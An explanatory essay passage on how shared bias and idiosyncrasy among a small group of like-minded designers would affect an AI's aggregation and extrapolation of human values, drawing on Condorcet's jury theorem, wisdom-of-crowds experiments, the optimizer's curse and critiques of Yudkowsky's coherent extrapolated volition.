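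Averaging can work even better when errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. If two people's errors are always equal in size and opposite in direction, the errors have a correlation of −1 and the average is exactly right. Davis-Stober and his co-authors similarly found that crowds gain most when their members' judgments systematically differ as much as possible. Like-minded designers are close to the opposite extreme.

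The same researchers proved that even where the simple average does worse than a skilful pick, some rule for combining the judgments, chosen in advance, makes the crowd wise. This follows from the squared-error argument. If you would pick Emil half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, a weighted average with those same numbers as weights gives 14%, with a squared error of 36, compared with an expected 66 for the pick. But because the weights sum to one, any bias B that every member shares remains in full in the weighted average. In the designers' case, weighting gets closer to 20% only because it gives more influence to Emil's idiosyncrasy, which happens to run opposite to the shared bias.

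## What changes when the group decides by majority vote?

Averaging suits questions with numerical answers. For yes-or-no questions, the obvious way to pool a group's values is to count votes. Suppose the five designers vote on whether a comfortably off person should give at least 5% of their income to strangers in need. The correct share in the example is 20%, so the correct vote is yes. Everyone votes yes except Ana, who favours 4%. Now suppose they vote on whether such a person should give at least 15%. The correct vote is still yes, but only Emil votes that way.

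The designers' shared bias is 10 points on both questions. It did no harm on the first, because most of them still ended up on the right side of the line, but it decided the outcome of the second. People like the designers favour 10% on average, so if their idiosyncrasies are as likely to be positive as negative, a large group of them will vote wrongly whenever the line falls between 10% and 20%, and correctly otherwise. Averaging passes the full 10-point bias on to the result whatever the question, whereas in a vote the bias either has no effect on the result or makes it completely wrong.

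### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group choosing between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and it has two premises:

- **Independence:** once you know which option is correct, learning that some members voted correctly tells you nothing about whether the others did.
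- **Competence:** every member has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is greater than one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If three members are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. In a very large group, the law of large numbers makes the share of correct votes close to each member's probability of being right, so the majority is almost certainly right if that probability is above one half. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of 100,000 voters who are each right with probability 0.51. Their majority is right with probability 0.99999999987.

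Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a sign that the premises are flawed. Most democracies have far more than 100,000 voters, so the theorem would imply that they are practically infallible on any yes-or-no question with a correct answer.

The same mathematics applies when p is below ½. If p is 0.49, the share of correct votes settles close to 49% as the group grows, so the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives a bound for both cases. The probability that the majority goes against the answer its members individually lean toward is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially with group size n.

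### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly blame the independence premise, and explain why with a story about economic advisers. Late in 2007, as US house prices start to fall, a government asks a panel of economists whether a recession is imminent and adopts the majority view. It prevents the economists from communicating, so they can't influence one another.

Their votes are still not independent, just as the designers' answers would not be independent if they worked in separate rooms. All the economists rely on the same public data, which might make the banks look much healthier than they are. They might also interpret the data with the same theory, such as one that assumes low correlations between the prices of certain credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against loans going bad). Even weather that gives everyone a headache could make them all worse at forecasting. Suppose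 a recession really is coming and you learn that the first economist has said no. The data are then more likely to be misleading, so the second economist is more likely to say no too.

The general rule is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two things are correlated but don't affect each other, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, apply it to jurors who are more inclined to see the good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will acquit too.

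### Independence against competence

An obvious way to restore independence is to hold the common causes fixed. Given the data, theories and weather that the advisers actually have, knowing that one adviser is wrong doesn't help us predict whether another is, so their votes are independent. But the advisers then have to be competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong, under those particular circumstances, and sometimes they won't be. Economists might be right about most yes-or-no questions in economics and still do worse than a coin toss when the data are as misleading as they were before the 2008 crisis.

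In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argued that no single meaning of the probabilities justifies both of the theorem's premises, which are that voters are independent and that they are competent. Competence is plausible but independence isn't if we hold few circumstances fixed, and the reverse is true if we hold many fixed.

Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this problem by holding all the common causes fixed and weakening the competence premise. In their version, p is the probability that a member is right given the circumstances of a particular question, so it varies from question to question. It must be the same for all members and tend to exceed one half, which means that for any amount ε, p equals ½ + ε at least as often as ½ − ε. For example, if members have a 0.4 chance of being right on some questions, they must have a 0.6 chance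 on at least as many others.

Under these premises, larger groups still do better on average across questions (or at least no worse), but their accuracy no longer approaches 1. It converges to

P(p > ½) + ½ P(p = ½)

As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. This follows from the law of large numbers. Let p be the probability that each member votes correctly given the shared circumstances. The majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right when p is above one half and almost certain to be wrong when p is below it. When p is exactly one half, the result is a coin toss.

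The claim that larger groups do better still depends on the weakened competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe advisers who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all questions and 0.49 on the other half. A single adviser is right 74% of the time, but the majority of 10,001 advisers is right only about 51% of the time. One adviser is almost always right on the easy half, so adding more helps little, while on the difficult half majority voting turns a slight tendency to err into near-certain error. The premise fails here because there are no questions where advisers are right with probability 0.51 to balance those where the probability is 0.49.

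Some moral questions may be like this. The designers would presumably all get the uncontroversial questions right, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. But if each designer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on the contested questions, one designer could do better overall than a large team of similar people.

### An example with 0.6 and 0.4

Suppose each member of a group is right with probability 0.6 on four fifths of questions and 0.4 on the remaining fifth, where something the members share misleads them. This case satisfies Dietrich and Spiekermann's premises. The table shows how often the majority is right.

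| Members | On the favourable four fifths | On the misleading fifth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Enlarging the group from one member to 101 raises overall accuracy (last column) from 0.56 to 0.79, which is almost the ceiling. The larger group is more reliably right on most questions, but more reliably wrong on the rest, the misleading ones. A single member gets two in five of the misleading questions right, while the group of 101 gets about one in fifty.

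When shared bias makes each member less than 50% likely to choose correctly, adding similar members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This is the biggest difference from averaging, where adding similar people never raises the expected squared error.

The size of the majority doesn't reveal the error either. About 60% of a large group votes for the correct answer on a favourable question, and about the same share votes for the wrong answer on a misleading one. Somebody who sees only a 60–40 result can't tell which kind of question it was, and should be about 80% confident in the majority no matter how many people voted.

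Whether a larger group is better depends on how much the misleading questions matter. If mistakes on all questions are equally bad, 101 members are much better than one. If the misleading fifth includes the questions where a mistake would be catastrophic, a single member picked at random might be the better choice, though that member would still have only a 0.4 chance of answering a misleading question correctly.

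### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find a similar ceiling by modelling one common cause in detail. In their model, the truth about a crime affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. Any body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the one a perfect reasoner would give, and each juror has a better than even chance of finding it.

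The ideal interpretation can still be wrong. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, which would fool even a perfect reasoner. Adding jurors removes mistakes in reading the evidence, so the majority becomes certain to match the ideal interpretation as the jury grows. The majority's probability of being correct therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

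Even a unanimous verdict may leave reasonable doubt. In an example of Dietrich and List's model, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence points to the correct verdict 90% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly with probability 0.6. If twelve jurors unanimously vote guilty, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.89. In Condorcet's model, where each juror is right about the verdict with probability 0.6, the same vote would give 0.99. Adding more unanimous jurors to Dietrich and List's model never raises the probability above 0.90, so if conviction requires 95%, no unanimous jury is large enough.

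Dietrich and List contrast this with a case in which each new juror brings new, independent evidence, as Condorcet's infallible crowds would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, and notes that something in the patient's physiology could still make all the tests fail. Adding engineers with the same education would mostly add interpretations of the same books. Some would bring new evidence from their own lives, as Emil did from going hungry as a child, so the designers are probably between the two cases but closer to the one with shared evidence.

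The two models differ in what can make a large group err. Dietrich and List's jurors reason well on average about every body of evidence, so a large jury errs only when the evidence would mislead even a perfect reasoner. Dietrich and Spiekermann also allow for shared mistakes in reasoning, such as those caused by a bad theory that all the advisers learned at university. A group of designers could both have misleading evidence and share mistakes in reasoning.

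### The shared-cause voting floor

Aksu restates the ceiling on the majority's accuracy as a floor on its error, which he calls the "shared-cause voting floor". He treats everything the voters have in common as a single factor and assumes that, once this factor is fixed, they vote independently and each is right with the same probability p. If p is never exactly one half, then as the group grows, the probability that the majority is wrong converges to the probability that p is below one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit already implies this, and the proof is only a few lines long. Aksu's more useful contribution is to relate the floor to the correlation between votes.

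Correlation between votes does not by itself create a floor on the majority's error rate. If the shared factor makes members more accurate on some questions than on others but always keeps them above one half, the majority still converges to the truth, only more slowly. In the 0.6/0.4 example, the correlation across questions between two members' being right is only 0.026. A group whose members are right with probability 0.51 on 72% of questions and 0.69 on the other 28% has the same average accuracy and practically the same correlation. Both groups therefore have about the same effective number of members, which stays below 40 however large they grow. Yet the first group's majority can never be right more than 80% of the time, while the second's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

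For a vote, we need to know both how strongly members' errors correlate and how often their shared influences make them more likely to be wrong than right. If members were right with probability 0.4 on *every* question, their errors would be uncorrelated, but the majority of a large group would almost always be wrong. This is the voting version of the human-wide bias that ρ didn't measure in averages.

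Some models of correlation do guarantee an error floor. Aksu shows that any positive correlation produces one in a common model where a shared factor with a bell-shaped distribution raises or lowers everyone's accuracy, because the factor will occasionally push everyone below one half. The floor can be tiny, though, when the correlation is small and the members are competent.

### Which premises hold for questions of value?

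All of these theorems assume a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes, and only some standards for values provide one, as discussed earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes theorems in which each voter tracks a different fact, such as which option is best for them personally, and the vote can still serve the collective interest. Such a vote among the designers could at best reveal what is good for designers.

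Condorcet's theorem also assumes that people vote sincerely. A juror might reason that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, treat that split as evidence, and vote against her own opinion. Strategic voting is less of a worry for extrapolation because the AI is supposed to work from people's values rather than their ballots.

Independence under fixed circumstances is still a fairly good assumption for moral opinions, because the common cause principle applies to them as much as to economic ones. It fails if some members copy others' votes. Discussion before the vote is less of a problem than it seems, because Dietrich and Spiekermann count it among the common causes. They argue that discussion should be judged by whether it makes members more competent. In the 0.6/0.4 example, if discussion turned half of the misleading questions into favourable ones, the ceiling would rise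 from 0.80 to 0.90, which adding members could not achieve. But people who already share the same information and ways of reasoning have little to teach each other, so like-minded designers might gain less from discussion than a mixed group would.

Competence is harder to defend. We can eventually check the economists' forecasts against what happened and count how often they were right. We have no comparable record for moral judgments, so it is difficult to show that people are right more often than wrong, and even harder to show that their accuracy tends to exceed one half in the way Dietrich and Spiekermann require. Companies also don't usually hire engineers for their moral judgment.

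When a vote has more than two options, members don't each need a better than even chance of choosing correctly. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that if the most popular option wins, a large group converges to the correct one as long as each member is more likely to choose it than any other single option. With three options, a probability of 0.4 for the correct one is enough if the two wrong ones get 0.3 each. Shared bias then leads the group to a wrong option by making it more popular than the correct one.

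A similar result applies when members grade how good or bad a practice is and the group adopts the median grade. According to a theorem by Morreau, the median converges to the correct grade if the gap between the probabilities of grading too high and too low is smaller than the probability of grading correctly. If 30% of people give the correct grade, 40% are too lenient and 30% are too harsh, a large group gets it right. But if the practice deserves the worst possible grade, every error is too lenient, so more than half of the members must grade it correctly. This makes the median less likely to be correct in the kind of case Yudkowsky worries about, a practice as terrible as slavery that its contemporaries consider normal.

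The members of almost any real group differ in competence. Suppose one person is right with probability 0.9 and two colleagues, voting independently, are each right with probability 0.6. Their majority is right with probability 0.79, which is worse than the first person deciding alone. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, worked out exactly when the theorem holds for independent voters of unequal competence. One sufficient condition is that everyone's accuracy exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. But this supports only the dubious conclusion that huge groups are infallible, and the more believable claim that each enlargement helps can still be false.

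One way to restore it is to choose members by lottery, drawing a new and larger group each time instead of adding weaker members to a strong core. Another is to treat members as interchangeable when we have no reason to expect any of them to be right more often than another. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of their theorem for this case. That version describes how confident an outsider should be in the group rather than how reliable the group is. Treating members this way fits moral questions quite well, since people who disagree about values usually also disagree about whose moral judgment is best, and Emil's colleagues would probably not have picked him.

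Equal competence is most plausible for a group of like-minded people, because people with the same background, information and ways of reasoning should be about equally good at answering. The designers may well be similar enough to come close to satisfying this premise, but that similarity also means they tend to be wrong about the same questions.

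## What does extrapolation do to each kind of error?

So far, the five designers' answers have stood for what they would want after extrapolation. To see what extrapolation does to their errors, we now treat 4, 9, 10, 13 and 19% as what they would say today. We can write the AI's extrapolation procedure as a function f, which takes a person's starting value x and returns their extrapolated value f(x). The correct answer is still 20%.

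Nobody knows what f looks like, but several things it might do are simple enough to calculate, and they affect shared bias and idiosyncrasy differently. Extrapolation can remove shared bias, which recruiting more like-minded people cannot do, but it can also turn idiosyncrasy into a new error the whole group shares.

### Correcting a false belief

Suppose all five designers have heard a false rumour that the diamond is in box A and, like Yudkowsky's Fred, believe it is there. They would vote for box A, and so would five hundred more people who had heard the same rumour. But telling everyone where the diamond is would correct all of them at once.

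The question about giving could work the same way. Suppose the designers all wrongly believe that corrupt officials steal most foreign aid, and that each would give 6 percentage points more after learning the truth. Their answers become 10, 15, 16, 19 and 25%, and the average rises from 11% to 17%. The shared bias shrinks from −10 to −4, while the idiosyncrasies stay the same. The group's squared error falls from 81 to 9.

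Emil gets worse, though, because without the false belief to offset his idiosyncrasy, he overshoots by 5 points. An AI that used only Emil's values would do better without correcting that belief.

The correction also depends on the AI having its facts right. If the AI overrated foreign aid and moved everybody up by 12 points instead of 6, the average would be 23%, and extrapolating more people with the same mistaken information would not lower it.

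It is harder to say how much shared bias rests on false beliefs. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose values seem to need correcting. One of them, Alfred, wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. Carlsmith thinks only Alfred's case is a straightforward mistake about the facts. Another character, Giovanni, thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit but fine to buy the suit instead of donating to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. He has to give up one of these opinions, and learning more about suits or children may not help him decide which. The designers' question about strangers in need seems to resemble Giovanni's problem at least as much as Alfred's.

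Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to handle some of these harder cases too. In one of his examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan. This could also remove a shared bias if the whole group has a motive that its members would reject once they noticed it, but it wouldn't remove a bias they would all endorse.

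### Multiplying every error by the same factor

Suppose each step of reflection multiplies everyone's distance from the correct answer by a number k. Reflection brings people closer if k is below 1 and takes them further away if k is above 1. After one step, a member's error B + e becomes kB + ke, and the group's expected squared error becomes k²(B² + σ²/n).

The table shows the result after ten steps for a group of ten that starts with a shared bias of 3 points and idiosyncrasies of about 10 points.

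| Factor per step | Shared bias | Typical idiosyncrasy (σ) | Typical error of the group's average | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 18.6 | 61.9 | 27 | 11 |

The crossover size, σ²/B², doesn't change because k² appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The error correlation doesn't change either. A long extrapolation is therefore no reason, by itself, to worry more about shared bias than about idiosyncrasy. It may be a reason to worry more about both, since a factor of 1.2 per step makes every error about six times as large after ten steps.

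The ratio does change if reflection affects the two kinds of error differently. If it halves the idiosyncrasies and leaves the shared bias unchanged, the crossover size falls from 11 to about 3. This seems likely for like-minded people, who can easily spot a colleague's odd opinion but have less reason to question one they all hold. But this is only a guess, and the earlier example of a false belief went the other way.

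Yudkowsky thought extrapolation could amplify or reduce differences, although he was discussing spread, the unpredictability of a single person's volition. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into "hundreds or millions of other decisions". But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, in which case extrapolation would reduce the spread.

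### Discussion that pulls everyone toward the average

To extrapolate people's values under CEV, an AI would have to simulate people influencing each other. Yudkowsky did not want it to predict the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", partly because dealing with other people helps to make us nicer.

In a simple model of discussion, each member moves halfway to the group's average in every round. The first round moves the designers' answers from 4, 9, 10, 13 and 19% to 7.5, 10, 10.5, 12 and 15%. After five rounds, they all lie between 10.8% and 11.3%. The average stays at 11%, still 9 points below the correct answer, because the members above it come down by as much in total as those below it go up.

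But the +1 of leftover idiosyncrasy in that average came from who happened to be on the team, and after the discussion it is part of a position that all five hold. In a group of ten with σ = 10, this sampling error is typically about 3 points. Two such groups, recruited from the same kind of people, would typically settle about 4.5 points apart, even though the members of each group agreed completely.

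Discussion also makes the likely sampling error look smaller than it is. Statisticians usually estimate this error from the disagreement within the sample. That method gives about 2.5 points for the designers' starting values and less than 0.1 after five rounds, although the average is just as uncertain as before.

Members of a real group rarely have equal influence on a discussion. Suppose one member of a group of ten has half of the total influence over the final position, and the other nine share the rest equally. If their idiosyncrasies are independent, the final position is only as precise as an equal average of 3.6 people's values. Discussion then makes the result less precise than an equal average of all ten starting values would have been.

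Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people only see each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 and how long its border with Italy is. Every student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. The students saw nobody else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's answers for the last two. The researchers paid the students for accuracy, not for agreeing.

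Seeing other people's answers strongly reduced the disagreement within groups but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group as a whole. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, so someone consulting the group would have been more likely to look in the wrong place. The students who saw others' answers also became more confident relative to students who didn't see them.

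This is close to the halfway model, except that the group error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of average they showed. A few enormous guesses pulled it far above most students' answers, and the typical answer was too low, so students who moved toward the average happened to move toward the truth. They warn that other questions might give a different result.

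The experiment is weaker evidence about extrapolation than about guessing, because the students exchanged only numbers, not reasons, and the questions were about facts. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people follow each other even more on matters of opinion, but they didn't test this. If a simulated Dina could tell a simulated Ana something Ana had never considered, the group's average might move, and the halfway model would no longer apply.

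*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models people as randomly moving particles that attract each other, and reproduces results from an earlier experiment. In this model, whether social influence improves accuracy depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start.

In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2020), Adjodah, Leng and colleagues had 2,037 finance professionals predict asset prices in seven rounds and revise their predictions after seeing other people's. Predictions that relied more on others were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less between rounds. They were also more accurate in the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, when markets were unusually uncertain. An AI that has only one attempt at extrapolating humanity's values might reasonably prefer the smaller variation,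 even if average accuracy were somewhat lower.

### Curvature, or why the order of averaging and extrapolating matters

Now suppose the AI extrapolates each member's values separately and averages the results. This gives the same answer as averaging first and then extrapolating if f is a straight line, but not if f is curved.

If extrapolation follows f(x) = x²/100, two people who start at 40 and 60 end at 16 and 36, which average 26. Someone who started at their average of 50 would end at 25. The two people share no bias, and their deviations of −10 and +10 from 50 cancel before extrapolation. Because the curve gets steeper as x increases, their deviations from 25 afterwards are −9 and +11, which leave an average offset of 1.

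To see that this doesn't depend on having two people, write a member's starting value as μ + e, where μ is the average over that kind of person. Then

f(μ + e) = μ²/100 + 2μe/100 + e²/100

When we average over many members, the middle term disappears because the idiosyncrasies e average zero. The last term remains because squares are never negative. Its average is σ²/100, which is 1 when σ = 10. The expected offset doesn't depend on the size of the group.

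If the AI averages first and then extrapolates the average, the expected offset is σ²/(100n) instead. It is 0.1 for ten people and shrinks as the group grows. For other smooth functions, the offset from extrapolating first is roughly half the second derivative of f times σ², so it can be negative.

The offset is small in this example, but it adds to any shared bias. Suppose the correct starting value is 50 and the members share a bias of 3. A very large group starts at 53 on average, and the average of its extrapolated values is 28.09 + 1 = 29.09, when it should be 25. The squared error is about 17, compared with about 10 if the AI had averaged the starting values before extrapolating.

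Lorenz and colleagues' data contain a much larger example of this. Students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. Their first estimates had an ordinary average of 2,644 but a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back, of 132. Many students had trouble with the order of magnitude. The conversion from logarithms to plain numbers curves upward, so a guess ten times too high is further from the truth in plain numbers than a guess ten times too low. Errors that nearly cancelled on the logarithmic scale therefore produced a huge overestimate in the ordinary average.

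Whether the offset is an error depends on the standard. If the standard is humanity's extrapolated volition, and we define this as the average of everyone's separately extrapolated values, then the offset is part of the correct answer. A narrow base can then be wrong just because its members are too similar. If humanity has σ = 10 and the designers have σ = 5, with the same average starting value, then humanity's offset is 1 and the designers' is 0.25. The designers fall 0.75 short even though they began without any group bias, and recruiting more people who are equally alike would not help.

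### Choosing the best-looking future

An AI that acts on people's values has to estimate how much the group would approve of each possible future on reflection, then pick one. Picking adds an error of its own, because an option is more likely to come top if the AI has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if you take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the highest, you should expect to be disappointed.

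The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options the average disappointment is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

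The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, but less quickly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the original simulation. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

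In a group, the error in each future's rating has a part that all members share and a part that is independent between members. A shared error that raises every future's rating equally is harmless here, because the same future still wins. Shared errors matter when they favour some futures over others. The table assumes that all the futures are in truth equally good, that these shared errors vary between futures with a standard deviation of 3, and that each member's independent error has a standard deviation of 10. It shows how much the group should expect to overestimate its favourite.

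| Members averaged | Best of 100 futures | Best of 1,000 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| Unlimited | 7.5 | 9.7 |

Averaging over more members removes only the independent part of the error, so the overestimate stops falling at 7.5 when the group chooses from 100 futures and at 9.7 when it chooses from 1,000. Searching more futures makes the overestimate larger, and even an unlimited group choosing from 1,000 overestimates its favourite more than a group of a hundred choosing from 100 does. A more capable AI can compare more futures, so the same shared bias could leave people more disappointed.

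Every future in the table is equally good, so the AI loses nothing by its choice, even though the result is disappointing. The choice itself goes wrong when the AI understands some futures less well than others, because its estimates of those futures have larger errors and reach the top more often. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and to pull unreliable estimates further. Suppose the values of futures average 0, with a variance of 100. One future is rated 20 with an error variance of 100, and another is rated 16 with an error variance of 25. The adjusted values are 10 and 12.8, so the second future ranks higher.

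*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, points out that a paper the blogger co-wrote, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used this kind of Bayesian adjustment. With a narrow base, it is hard to know how strongly to adjust, because disagreement between members shows the size of their independent errors but not of the errors they share, and the adjustment needs both.

Yudkowsky proposed, for other reasons, a rule that would reduce the problem. Under this rule, the AI would need much more consensus to steer humanity into one particular future than to keep it out of one. In his example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. An AI that mostly rules out bad futures doesn't have to rely on the highest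 rating among thousands. But later in the essay, he decided that the rule might not belong in the AI's initial design, because it could make the programmers' first version too hard to replace.

### Tipping points and multiple endpoints

All the calculations so far assume that people who start close together end up reasonably close together, but reflection might not work like that. Suppose it has a tipping point at 12%, so that anyone who starts above it gradually argues themselves up to 20% and anyone who starts below it settles at 5%.

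Extrapolated separately, Ana, Boris and Chen end at 5%, and Dina and Emil end at 20%. If the designers first talk until they agree on their average, 11%, they all end at 5%. If Boris, who starts at 9%, is replaced by someone who starts at 15%, the average rises to 12.2%, and after talking they all end at 20%. A 6-point difference in one member's starting value therefore moves the group's result by 15 points.

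As the group grows, shared bias increasingly determines the outcome, much as it did in majority voting. People like the designers start at 10% on average. If their idiosyncrasies follow a bell curve with σ = 5, one of them chosen at random has a 34% chance of starting above the tipping point. The chance is 19% for the average of five people, 2% for 25 and almost zero for 100, so a larger group of the same kind of people is more likely to reach the wrong endpoint.

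The choice of procedure can have a similar effect if different procedures settle into different stable results, which Yudkowsky called "self-consistent attractors". He thought the procedures might instead all lead to much the same place, and suggested that the AI could survey the possibilities and see whether one stood out. If several remained, he was content as long as life in them was good. He also accepted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect humanity's ultimate destiny.

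Carlsmith, by contrast, criticises the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. An imaginary robot called Clippy has "maximise paperclips" written into it, so we can give it more information and check that its goal stays the same. Humans have no written goal to check. Our desires, beliefs and habits of thought are a jumble, and the procedure that turns them into consistent values partly determines what those values are.

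He considers three ways of choosing the procedure and finds problems with all of them. We could pick one without consulting the person's attitudes, such as giving them full information. But the order in which someone learns and experiences things might affect what they end up valuing, even if they eventually get through everything. We could use the procedure the person currently favours, but they may be undecided about that as well, or favour one that would lock in their mistakes. Or we could use the one they would favour after idealisation, but this is circular, since even a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

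One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statement. An altruist has to decide whether the idealisation should include reading it. They would call it brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which judgement is right.

When an AI extrapolates a group's values, it matters whether it does so in the same way for everyone. Suppose the order in which people meet arguments shifts their final answer up or down by about 8 points. If the AI gives each of 100 people their own random order, these shifts mostly cancel, and the average moves by about 0.8 points. If it gives everyone the same order, the average moves by about 8 points, however many people there are. An AI that uses one standard procedure for everyone therefore turns an arbitrary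 choice into a shared error, provided there is a correct answer. If Carlsmith is right that there sometimes isn't one, the 8 points in those cases are a difference between two outcomes, not an error.

The LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* gives a reason to expect people to diverge. It uses the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a utilitarian and a libertarian. You could predict very little from their ideologies about whether they are polite or kind in daily life, more about how they vote, and a great deal about how they would redesign the universe with complete power. One person's paradise might be hell for the others. So the further the AI extrapolates, the harder it becomes to find agreement.

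If this is right, everyday agreement is a poor guide to how a group's extrapolated values will compare with anyone else's. The designers could agree with farmers and nurses on everyday matters and still have a large group bias about the long-term future.

The author proposes finding humanity's common volition first and then extrapolating it. This would also avoid the offset from curvature, since people's values are combined before f is applied. But the AI would then extrapolate a composite person who doesn't exist. With a tipping point at 12%, a composite of the designers would end at 5%, and the other designers would never get to consider the arguments that moved Dina and Emil to 20%.

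Commenters on the post suspected that the divergence comes from thinking too abstractly. One argued that people differ less when reality constrains them than when they indulge in "flights of fantasy". Another suggested that the AI could remove most of the abstract thinking by having people imagine particular situations they would live in. On this view, we should find out how a Marxist and a libertarian would each feel after a year of living in their ideal societies, rather than ask them what those societies are.

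### The case that reflection converges and corrects

Yudkowsky is optimistic mainly because people have corrected themselves before. He thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wants the AI to continue that improvement. To people who think the rest of humanity is too rotten to extrapolate, he replies that when they imagine a terrible future and recoil from it, the standard they judge it by comes from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to work through the part of people that recoils.

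This is a good argument that humans have what they need to correct human errors. It doesn't follow that reflection will draw on it, or that every small group has enough of it. Yudkowsky wrote that he thought extrapolation would seek out "the light in human nature" but wasn't sure. The historical record is also hard to interpret, because we judge past changes by the values that resulted from them. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. We think they would be wrong, but we would favor our own values over theirs whichever way history had gone, if it had also shaped our values.

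Commenters under the LessWrong post offered another reason to expect convergence. People who disagree can compromise on a joint plan instead of trying to conquer each other, and history seems to show increasing cooperation. Someone replied that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. Even if the trend did continue, people who agree on a plan could still have quite different values.

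Reflection can make people converge without correcting the error they share. Suppose each step of reflection moves everyone 30% of the way toward 17%. After ten steps, all five designers are within half a point of 17%, and their idiosyncrasies have almost vanished, but they are all still about 3 points short of the correct answer. If every human being would converge on 17%, that 3-point error is human-wide bias, and a base of one person would do as well as a base of everyone. If engineers converge on 17% and nurses on 22%, the endpoints contain group bias, and the choice of base matters a lot.

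Despite his doubts, Carlsmith expects at least partial convergence. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. Neither the path nor the base makes much difference where nearly all the endpoints agree. Such agreement may cover most of what we would want to forbid an AI to do, but much less of what we would want it to build.

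### Which of these effects are theorems?

The conclusions of the calculations above follow from their assumptions about f, whatever people's values are like. Nobody has run a real extrapolation, so any claim about whether one would satisfy those assumptions is conjecture.

| Effect | What the mathematics establishes | What remains a conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | An error that rests wholly on a false belief disappears with the belief | That much moral error is of this kind, and that the AI's facts are right |
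| A common factor | The ratio of shared bias to idiosyncrasy stays the same | That reflection affects both kinds equally |
| Moving halfway to the average | Disagreement vanishes and the average stays put | That simulated people would pool opinions more than they exchange reasons |
| Curvature | Separate extrapolation leaves an offset that group size doesn't reduce | How strongly extrapolation curves, and in which direction |
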